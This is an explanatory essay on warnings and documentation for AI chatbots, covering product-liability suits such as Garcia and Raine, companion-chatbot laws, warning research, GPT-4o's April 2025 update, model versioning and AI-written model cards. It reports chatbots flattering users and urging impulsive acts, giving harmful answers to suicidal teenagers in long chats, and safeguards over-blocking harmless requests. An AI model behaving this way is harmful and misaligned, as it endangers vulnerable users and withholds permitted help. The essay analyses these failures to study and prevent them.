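A drill can work exactly as its maker intended and still be legally defective because the maker didn't warn people about a danger. In an ordinary negligence case, a company can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent harm. Product liability is usually "strict". The Dispatch, a news magazine, explains that the company then pays for harm from a defective product, including one whose defect is a missing warning, however hard it tried to prevent the harm.

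This liability has limits, which vary by state. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a maker must warn only of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Makers generally needn't warn of obvious dangers, such as a knife's edge, but they must consider foreseeable misuse, such as someone standing on the top step of a ladder.

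The warning must also be adequate, which means it has to reach the people at risk and convey how serious the danger is. "Take care when changing the disc" would probably be inadequate. Finally, the injured person has to establish causation by showing that a proper warning would have changed what happened.

Developers of large AI models will find it hard to deny knowing about a risk that they have tested for and described in a published system card. These cards are written mostly for experts, but lawyers for injured users can also read them.

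### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented people. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The company had argued that product liability didn't apply because its app was a service. Judge Anne Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas in its conversations, and treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about design choices, such as failing to check users' ages or programming characters to use human mannerisms. She also found that the company, by releasing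 the app, had created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown that she routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring Garcia to plead this at the outset, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

Her claim depends on who should have received the warning. Sewell's therapist didn't know that he used Character.AI, and his parents took away his phone without knowing what the company knew about the app's risks. A notice on Sewell's screen might never have reached the adults who could act on it. A technical writer doing audience analysis would have listed parents as a separate audience.

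In the same ruling, Conway cited Florida law that could have hurt Garcia later, under which a person who never read a label can't blame the injury on its wording. Taken alone, this rule benefits a company whose warning nobody reads, although courts in some states make an exception when the plaintiff argues that the warning was too hard to notice.

The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The case did not test his suggestion, because the parties settled in January 2026 before any jury considered what an adequate warning would have been. Character.AI's owner went bankrupt in October, and a bipartisan group of states asked the bankruptcy court for protections for children, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids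 and Consumers* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases still open

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes two counts of failure to warn and alleges that OpenAI hadn't told ChatGPT's users about a specific hazard.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. It said ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI already knew this and hid it, and also cites the system card for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5%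 in conversations with several turns. OpenAI meant the newer, multi-turn test to be harder in general, so conversation length may explain only part of the gap.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", since its terms forbid asking for advice on self-harm. Under the terms, users also agree not to rely on output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had broken the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Metz in Bloomberg.

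Two parts of OpenAI's defence conflict, because a company that trains its chatbot to refer suicidal users to a hotline has foreseen that suicidal people will use it. The referrals may still help OpenAI on causation, because a jury could decide that one more warning would have made no difference.

| Case | The question about warnings | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Should the company have warned parents? | The parties settled in January 2026 |
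| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Did OpenAI hide that safeguards weaken in long chats? | Pending in San Francisco |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Should OpenAI have warned that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions? | A federal judge refused in April to halt it |
| Florida State University shooting suit | Did OpenAI have any duty to warn? | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court consolidated 12 such cases in February. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judges have so far ruled mainly on whether and where cases can proceed. They haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, and Conway said only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold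 that they were.

Some lawsuits also concern medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. In another suit that Law360 covers, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for coming off the drug that kept her alive.

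In October 2026, eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI mainly of claiming without foundation that its products were safe, including through the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on its app (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This is a deception claim about what the company said, rather than a failure-to-warn claim about what it left out. A developer that pairs a reassuring launch page with a vague disclaimer could face both kinds of claim.

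### What companion-chatbot laws put on the screen

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and most voice assistants in smart speakers. It could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because it depends on what the system can do, not how the company markets it.

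| Notice | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled | The law gives no fixed time |
| You are interacting with AI | Users the operator knows are minors | The law gives no fixed time |
| Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction |
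| Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | All users | On the app, website or other point of access |
| Referral to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline | A user who expresses suicidal thoughts | When the user expresses them |

Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that the law, SB 243, doesn't explain how to apply its reasonable-person test. It suggests that companies disclose anyway. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives SB 243 more force than the voluntary standards for model cards. New York's law on AI companions is simpler. It requires operators to tell users of all ages that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

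None of California's standing notices is a complete hazard statement. The notice that a chatbot is not human names no hazard, and a lonely 15-year-old may already know it. The notice that chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" comes closer, but a parent can't learn from it which minors are at risk, what might happen to them or what to do. Only the crisis referral gives its reader something definite to do, and it appears when the danger is already present.

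A warning for parents based on what OpenAI has acknowledged would be very different:

> **WARNING FOR PARENTS**
> This chatbot's safeguards can fail in long conversations. It can give harmful answers to a child who is thinking about suicide. Your child could die. Turn on parental alerts, and ask your child what they talk about with it. If you are worried, call or text 988 (US).

ChatGPT now has alerts of this kind, which OpenAI announced after the Raine suit. The developer should show this warning when a parent sets up an account, because a child in distress needs a shorter message with the referral instead.

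Legislators also removed some design rules from the bill. A July 2025 version, summarised in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), required reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. This rule was aimed at the attachment that families describe in court. Another draft required regular independent audits, according to the California State Assembly. The final law, SB 243, contains neither rule. It keeps the break reminder, but it is more than a labelling law because it also requires operators to maintain a protocol against suicide content and to take reasonable measures against sexual images for minors.

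### From noticing to complying

Michael Wogalter is a psychologist who has studied warnings since the 1980s. His communication-human information processing model starts with the source of a warning, such as a manufacturer, and the channel, such as a screen. The reader then has to notice the warning, keep attending to it, understand and remember it, believe it, and be motivated to act safely. A failure at any stage stops the rest. If 80% of the people who reached each of those five stages got through it, about 33 in 100 would get through all five.

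The FDA asks for comprehension studies, which test one of these stages. SB 243 sets a standard for the first stage by requiring "clear and conspicuous" notices but has no requirement for the others.

Cigarette packs offer unusually good evidence on whether warnings change behaviour. *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants and found that warnings with pictures outperformed text warnings on 20 of 23 outcomes. Most of the outcomes were measures such as attention and intentions. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that put picture or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text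 group had not smoked for at least a week. The effect would matter across millions of smokers, but more than nine in ten people in both groups were still smoking.

People also comply less with warnings when complying takes more effort. In *Effectiveness of Warnings*, Wogalter, Godfrey and colleagues (1987) put a sign on a door asking people to use another one. Nearly everyone obeyed when the other door was next to it, and almost nobody did when it was a walk away. *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) also identifies the burden of complying as an influence on behaviour. This suggests that chatbot users may often ignore "check important information", which asks them to redo the work they opened the chatbot to avoid.

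People pay less attention to warnings they have seen before. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports a brain-imaging study in which visual processing of computer security warnings dropped sharply at only the second viewing. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to more than 25 million real browser warnings. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, which are often false alarms. So people heed some warnings, but they learn which ones rarely matter.

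Users are likely to stop noticing an identical reminder every three hours. The reminder may also fail to reach the users it is meant for. The Raine complaint puts Adam's use at an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. In one sitting that would trigger one reminder, and in two sittings of under two hours it could trigger none. *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that people who seek out a chatbot already know what it is, and that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone isolated. This effect has not yet been measured. An operator could test it by comparing the fixed reminder with one that varies and suggests a particular person to call.

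### Disclaimers inside the answers

A chatbot can put a warning in its answer, where the reader is already looking. Developers have largely stopped doing this for medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive models from several companies 500 health questions. The share of answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images such as mammograms, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

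The count covers only statements that the AI isn't qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor, so the models may still often give the most useful part of a warning. Models have also become much more accurate, and a disclaimer on every correct answer about hay fever would teach people to skip the one about chest pain. Removing the blanket disclaimer is therefore defensible, but the developers would have done better to replace it with specific warnings on questions where an error could kill, such as stopping an epilepsy drug.

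The wording of warnings matters in the few experiments that exist. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a standing disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people doing logic and estimation tasks. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the AI.

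The difference between the results makes sense, because a standing disclaimer lowers trust in every answer, including the correct ones, while doubt attached to one answer helps the reader decide whether to trust that answer. This only helps if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Who carries the blame

Critics object that warnings move responsibility from the company, which could change the product, to the user, who can't. Machine-safety rules rank warnings last among safety measures for a related reason. US law has sometimes encouraged this shift. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law that Florida follows, lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. The research on compliance makes that a poor assumption. OpenAI's reliance on its terms of service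 in the Raine case fits the pattern critics fear, in which a contract term takes the place of a safeguard.

The American Law Institute changed its position in the *Restatement (Third)* (1998). Under the new rule, a company can't rely on a warning when it could reasonably have designed the danger out of the product. In states that follow this rule, a plaintiff can win on the design even when the warning was clear, which answers the legal part of the objection.

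Warnings also have a practical use. Design changes take time and don't remove every risk, and in the meantime parents can act only on what the company has disclosed. Garcia complained that nobody had warned her. The objection to warnings succeeds against terms of service and blanket disclaimers, which protect the company without helping users. It is much weaker against a specific warning, which also requires the developer to admit publicly that a safeguard fails.

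### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its labelling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, warnings can't make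 an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, including through their terms of service, although a court can reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault. Makers can also no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if an update under their control caused it, or if they failed to supply an update needed for safety. A developer who changes a chatbot every few weeks therefore remains responsible for each version.

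It is less certain that a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect. According to the preamble, information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of error. The patient could answer, much as Conway reasoned in Florida, that the software is defective because it produces wrong doses. No European court has yet had to decide between these arguments under the new rules.

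## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and documents for models that change

A developer liable for every version of its chatbot also needs to update its documents with each version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the only document they had about the change was a short release note with no indication of this behavior.

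### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, on 2 May 2025, it published a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

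The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. But whether users like a model is a poor test of whether it is too eager to please. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

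In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, OpenAI told users that the model was now better at choosing when to save memories and at solving science and maths problems, and was "more proactive". The note ended "we hope you agree!" and didn't mention the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI later admitted that the note had contained too little information, and that it hadn't announced the update more widely because it had expected the changes to be subtle.

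OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a regular user could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

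OpenAI knew enough on launch day to write a note like this:

> **GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025**
>
> We trained this version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of our testers thought it behaved slightly oddly. We have not tested whether it agrees with people too easily. It could encourage you in a bad decision. Before you act on its advice, ask it for the best reasons not to, and talk to someone you trust.

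Few companies would publish that. But an employee who had to write the third sentence might well have asked for the test first.

### The promise to list known limitations

On 2 May OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. It also promised to explain the known limitations of each incremental update, "so users can understand the good and the bad".

OpenAI's early notes on model changes were mixed. On 7 June 2025 it announced a more natural voice for ChatGPT and warned that the voice might vary oddly in pitch or produce sounds resembling adverts or background music. This warning describes a real limitation in plain language. But on 6 June OpenAI had announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. That version was less than a week old, and the release notes contain no entry for its release.

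In 2026 OpenAI has announced updates regularly but has stopped listing their limitations in the notes. Between January and August the notes have five entries about changes to how an existing ChatGPT model answers, and none has a section on limitations. Neither does the entry for 29 October, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. That day, 18 months after the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make it less flattering. The update applied only to people on the cheaper plans or without an account, and to the model that paying users get after reaching their message limit.

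Some of the 2026 changes did have drawbacks. On 10 January OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question, because people preferred faster answers. By mistake it also shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. The notes record this under 4 February, the day OpenAI fixed it, so for more than three weeks people who chose Extended got less thinking time than before. In March OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary "caveats", but it didn't say whether any of these were health warnings.

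OpenAI may not have known of any drawbacks to some of these updates, and it can list limitations in launch posts and system cards. But it promised to put them beside the announcement, where people who want to know what changed will look.

### What can change under one name

The manual for a grinder can identify the product by a model number because the grinder will be the same machine in five years. MCAS outgrew its description while Boeing was still developing the 737 MAX, but an AI service can outgrow its documents on any afternoon after release. NIST's advice on freshness is to keep up with the model, but the model is only one of the things that move:

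| Part of the service | What it does | A change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets, which determine how the model responds | GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 |
| Thinking time | How long the model works before answering | The Extended setting lost time by mistake in January 2026 |
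| Safeguards | Filters that block or divert requests | Anthropic's Fable 5 began flagging more harmless coding requests in July 2026 |
| Tools | Features the model can use | GPT-5.5 lost canvas, a ChatGPT writing and coding feature, in May 2026 |
| Routing | Which model answers a given request | From October 2025, OpenAI sent conversations showing acute distress to GPT-5 Instant |

Routing causes the most trouble for a writer because the name on the screen may cover several models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October 2026, people on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, and people on paid plans such as Plus got GPT-6 Sol. Only the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. A warning based on Astra's test results could be wrong for most people using GPT-6.

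### Which product the Fable 5 card describes

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, is a harder case, because the model that answers depends on the question. Anthropic runs it alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for potential misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed much like Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards.

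An average of under 5% of sessions can still mean nearly every session for some people. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions a day, 20 of them in its chemistry laboratory. If Opus 4.8 answers in all 20 and nowhere else, the company's rate is only 2%, but the chemists have in effect bought Opus 4.8. This is plausible, since Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

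A chemist who reads the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore has to work out which results apply. For cybersecurity, Anthropic does state that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 because of the switch. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that after a switch the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Someone who asks one question about a virus and then spends an hour on a budget will do the budget with the older model unless they notice and switch back.

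Users had no such notice of one safeguard, apparently the one that Simula's reviewers criticised, which weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a single paragraph of the system card, expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and apologised after researchers protested. The disclosure was accurate and public, but it was useless to a person wondering why they had received a poor answer.

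More changes followed under the same name:

| Date in 2026 | What happened to Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with flagged questions going to Opus 4.8 |
| 10 June | Anthropic says it will make the hidden restriction visible |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access because of US export controls |
| 1 July | Access returns, with a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | Fallbacks on biology questions drop by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and those that remain go to Opus 5 |

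Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the July change, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the August one. Both posts state clearly what got worse or stayed blocked, which OpenAI's notes usually don't. But a hospital that tested Fable 5 on questions about lab results in June was mostly testing Opus 4.8, and its findings were out of date by mid-August.

Documents for a service like this need to be organised by the user's task. The chemist needs to know which model will answer chemistry questions today, while the safety researcher needs to know what the strongest model can do with its safeguards off. A half-page table showing which models answer questions on each topic would be enough for the chemist.

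### Measuring a change

Researchers were trying to measure unannounced changes to models well before the GPT-4o update. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

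Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the apparent decline mostly reflected a change in the model's usual answer. After numbers that weren't prime were added to the test, accuracy fell less but still substantially, from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what random guessing would score. Chen and colleagues, who ran both tests, attributed part of this drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

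Fewer of the June version's programs worked because it wrapped its code in formatting marks, which a computer can't run. The code inside was not necessarily any worse. But a company's software that ran the model's output directly would have broken overnight, and with a single line in a release note, its engineers would have known to strip the marks out.

More recent figures suggest that smaller changes are hard to detect. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on a test of scientific computing tasks in Anthropic's own run and 21.4% on the test's public leaderboard. Anthropic puts the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, at 3.5 to 4.5 points, so two scores would have to differ by roughly 10 to 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, a much larger difference than that, but an update that made a model three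 points worse could go unnoticed.

Anthropic's figures also roughly indicate the effect of safeguards. On a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9%. Anthropic says the diversions to Opus probably lowered Fable's results.

### Dated versions and retirement notices

Dated versions, which stay the same, are the most useful remedy so far. Companies that call OpenAI's models from their own software can choose a dated version or one that OpenAI keeps updating. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI put its latest GPT-4o update into "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned a dated version for later. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June 2023 versions because OpenAI still offered both.

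A dated model version has fixed weights, but the safeguards around it may still change. People who use ChatGPT at home can't choose a dated version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one poster asked for a simple list of changes before each update and the option to delay it. The FDA already asks makers of AI medical devices about both telling users what changed and letting them delay updates.

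Dated versions also expire, and the amount of notice varies widely. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would retire its o3 model and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. For GPT-4o, the notes gave 15 days. The entry for GPT-5.1 is dated the day the models left ChatGPT, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT in July 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire it from the service on 23 December, less than six months later.

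A retirement notice ought to be the easiest of these documents to write well, because the developer knows exactly what will happen and when. OpenAI's notices give the date and often the replacement, but not what a person should check. A teacher who has spent months refining a prompt for marking essays also needs a sentence like this: "Try your saved prompts on the new model before 23 December, because it may answer them differently."

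### Addenda and cards that report only differences

OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, and the April 2025 update was not one of them. For smaller releases, the company sometimes refers users to an older card or adds to it. It referred o3-pro users to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same, and it published a short addendum to the GPT-5 card for GPT-5.1.

Addenda save work for the writer and pass some of it to the reader, who has to find the original and work out which parts still hold. Full cards pass on a different kind of work. Anthropic has published three for the Fable models:

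| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the last card |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

Reading the first two in full would have taken a deployer more than ten hours, and the second was out of date ten weeks after it appeared. Much of that reading is repetition. Mowshowitz now covers only what is new in each card, and found no meaningful differences between the training section for Fable 5.2 and earlier ones. A reader who hadn't read the earlier cards would have to compare them line by line to know that.

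Anthropic could do that comparison once for everybody. A card that reported only differences would be much shorter, but a newcomer could make little sense of it, and small declines could add up. Suppose a model misses 10 urgent messages in 100, and each of six updates makes it miss one more. Every difference card would report a trivial change, while the miss rate would rise from 10% to 16%. A difference card would therefore also need to compare the model with the original, as the rule in the FDA's change plans requires.

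*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes replacing the fixed card with a record that the developer keeps updating. The researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, borrow from computer security, where each publicly known flaw gets a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. Their Hazard-Aware System Card would give a similar number to each AI safety hazard that a developer has fixed. They also want more of the card to be machine-readable, so that a company's systems could check it automatically.

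In April 2025, such a number would have let a counselling charity whose clients used ChatGPT look up the hazard, see the dates and know which conversations to ask about. But these numbers cover flaws that a developer has found and fixed, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update without having found its flaw. The format would also suit security teams much better than the charity's clients.

### What to copy from aircraft and software manuals

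Aircraft makers regularly revise their manuals and follow established conventions for doing so. A flight manual has a revision number and a date. A list at the front gives the current revision of every page, and a vertical bar in the margin marks changed text. If a change is urgent, the maker issues a temporary revision or the regulator sends operators a directive with a deadline. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA gave airlines three days to amend their copies of the 737 MAX flight manual.

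Software developers use a convention called semantic versioning, in which a product's version has three numbers and the first goes up only when a change could break programs built on the old version. Under that rule, the formatting marks that GPT-4 began adding in June 2023 would have required raising the first number, even if OpenAI considered them minor.

Most of this would transfer easily. Anthropic could mark changed results in each new card with a bar, and list at the front which version of the model and safeguards each chapter describes. For Fable 5 in August, that list would have shown at a glance that the results on biology requests came from the June safeguards. A developer can also do something aircraft makers can't, which is to put the notice in front of the person at the moment it applies. The August change could have appeared to anyone who asked Fable 5 a health question:

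> **Fable 5 now answers more health questions itself.**
> It still passes questions about viruses, poisons and drug design to another model, Opus 5. Each answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. After a switch, you can choose Fable 5 again.

An airline keeps flying with its old software until it installs the new version, whereas a chatbot changes for everyone at once. Developers could let business customers delay an update for a month or so, as they already do in effect with dated versions. But a company could hardly offer a delay for a safeguard that closes a dangerous gap.

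The other difficulty is that a change bar is useful only if the writer knows what changed. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that it would like to explain exactly how GPT-4o's answers now differed, but that working out how to do so was still a research problem. An engineer who redesigns a valve knows which page of the manual to revise, but a developer who retrains a model has to test it again to find out what changed, and can mark only the changes its tests detect.

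It is therefore worth separating the parts of a document that go out of date quickly from those that don't. Instructions for seeing which model answered, switching back and deciding when to check an answer elsewhere could stay the same through several models, so a developer could justify the effort of testing them properly on readers. The error rates and the list of diverted topics could go on a dated page that the developer replaces with every update.

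## Documentation written by AI systems

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks needs new documents just as often, and a language model can draft them in minutes. The manual standard 82079-1 does not forbid this, but it requires correct information, competent authors and an evaluation of the finished text. A company that drafts with AI therefore needs someone qualified to correct the draft. How well that works depends on which mistakes the drafts contain and whether the reviewer can spot them.

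### How a language model fills in a model card

The first attempts went badly. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) posed 20 questions about each of 25 models, and the language models of the time answered them poorly. A year later, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, presented CardGen, which breaks a model card into 31 questions and handles each one like this:

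1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It reads the section headings in the model's research paper and in the README, the introductory page of its code, and picks the sections most likely to hold the answer.
3. It guesses an answer from general knowledge. The guess serves only as a search query, because a passage with the real answer will probably resemble it.
4. The system retrieves the closest passages, and a language model writes the answer from them.

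Human judges compared 50 model cards by Hugging Face staff with cards that seven language models wrote for the same AI models. The judges evidently ranked the cards on each quality from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), since the eight scores for each quality add up to 36.

| Average rank score | Written by people | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.24 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 4.99 |
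| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 4.51 |

Human-written cards ranked lowest for completeness but highest for accuracy, narrowly ahead of those by Claude 3 Opus. The rankings don't measure whether any of the cards was good enough to use. The generated cards typically ran to more than 4,000 words, compared with the one or two pages proposed in 2019, so they were more complete partly because they were less minimalist.

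Liu and colleagues warn that developers' papers can overstate what a model does, and that a card generated from those papers will repeat the overstatement. A generated card also can't include a limitation that nobody wrote down. OpenAI had no test for flattery before the GPT-4o update, so a card generated from its records would not have mentioned the problem.

### What the 2026 studies measured

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a system that generated cards for 48 popular models on Hugging Face. A jury of AI models checked each section against the files it cited and found 26 of the cards (54%) entirely correct. The others typically had one wrong section out of 34. In 60% of the errors, the card contradicted its source, for instance on the size of a dataset, and in about 23% the system had made something up. The rest were mostly citations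 that the jury could not confirm, in some cases only because the researchers had shortened the files. The researchers did not check the jury's verdicts by hand.

An AI system can cite a real document for the wrong version of a product, an error that would be familiar to anyone who maintains manuals. The AI-written card for whisper-large-v3, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, lists 80 frequency channels in the model's input and cites the research paper. The model's configuration file lists 128. The paper describes the original Whisper, and OpenAI changed the number in version 3.

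The generated cards also left different sections empty from the cards that people had written:

| Section | Empty in cards by people, out of 48 | Empty in generated cards, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| How to use | 0 | 9 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| How the developer prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |

The system recovered technical details that people had omitted, but it left out advice more often than they did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system because the researchers chose models whose existing cards were unusually long.

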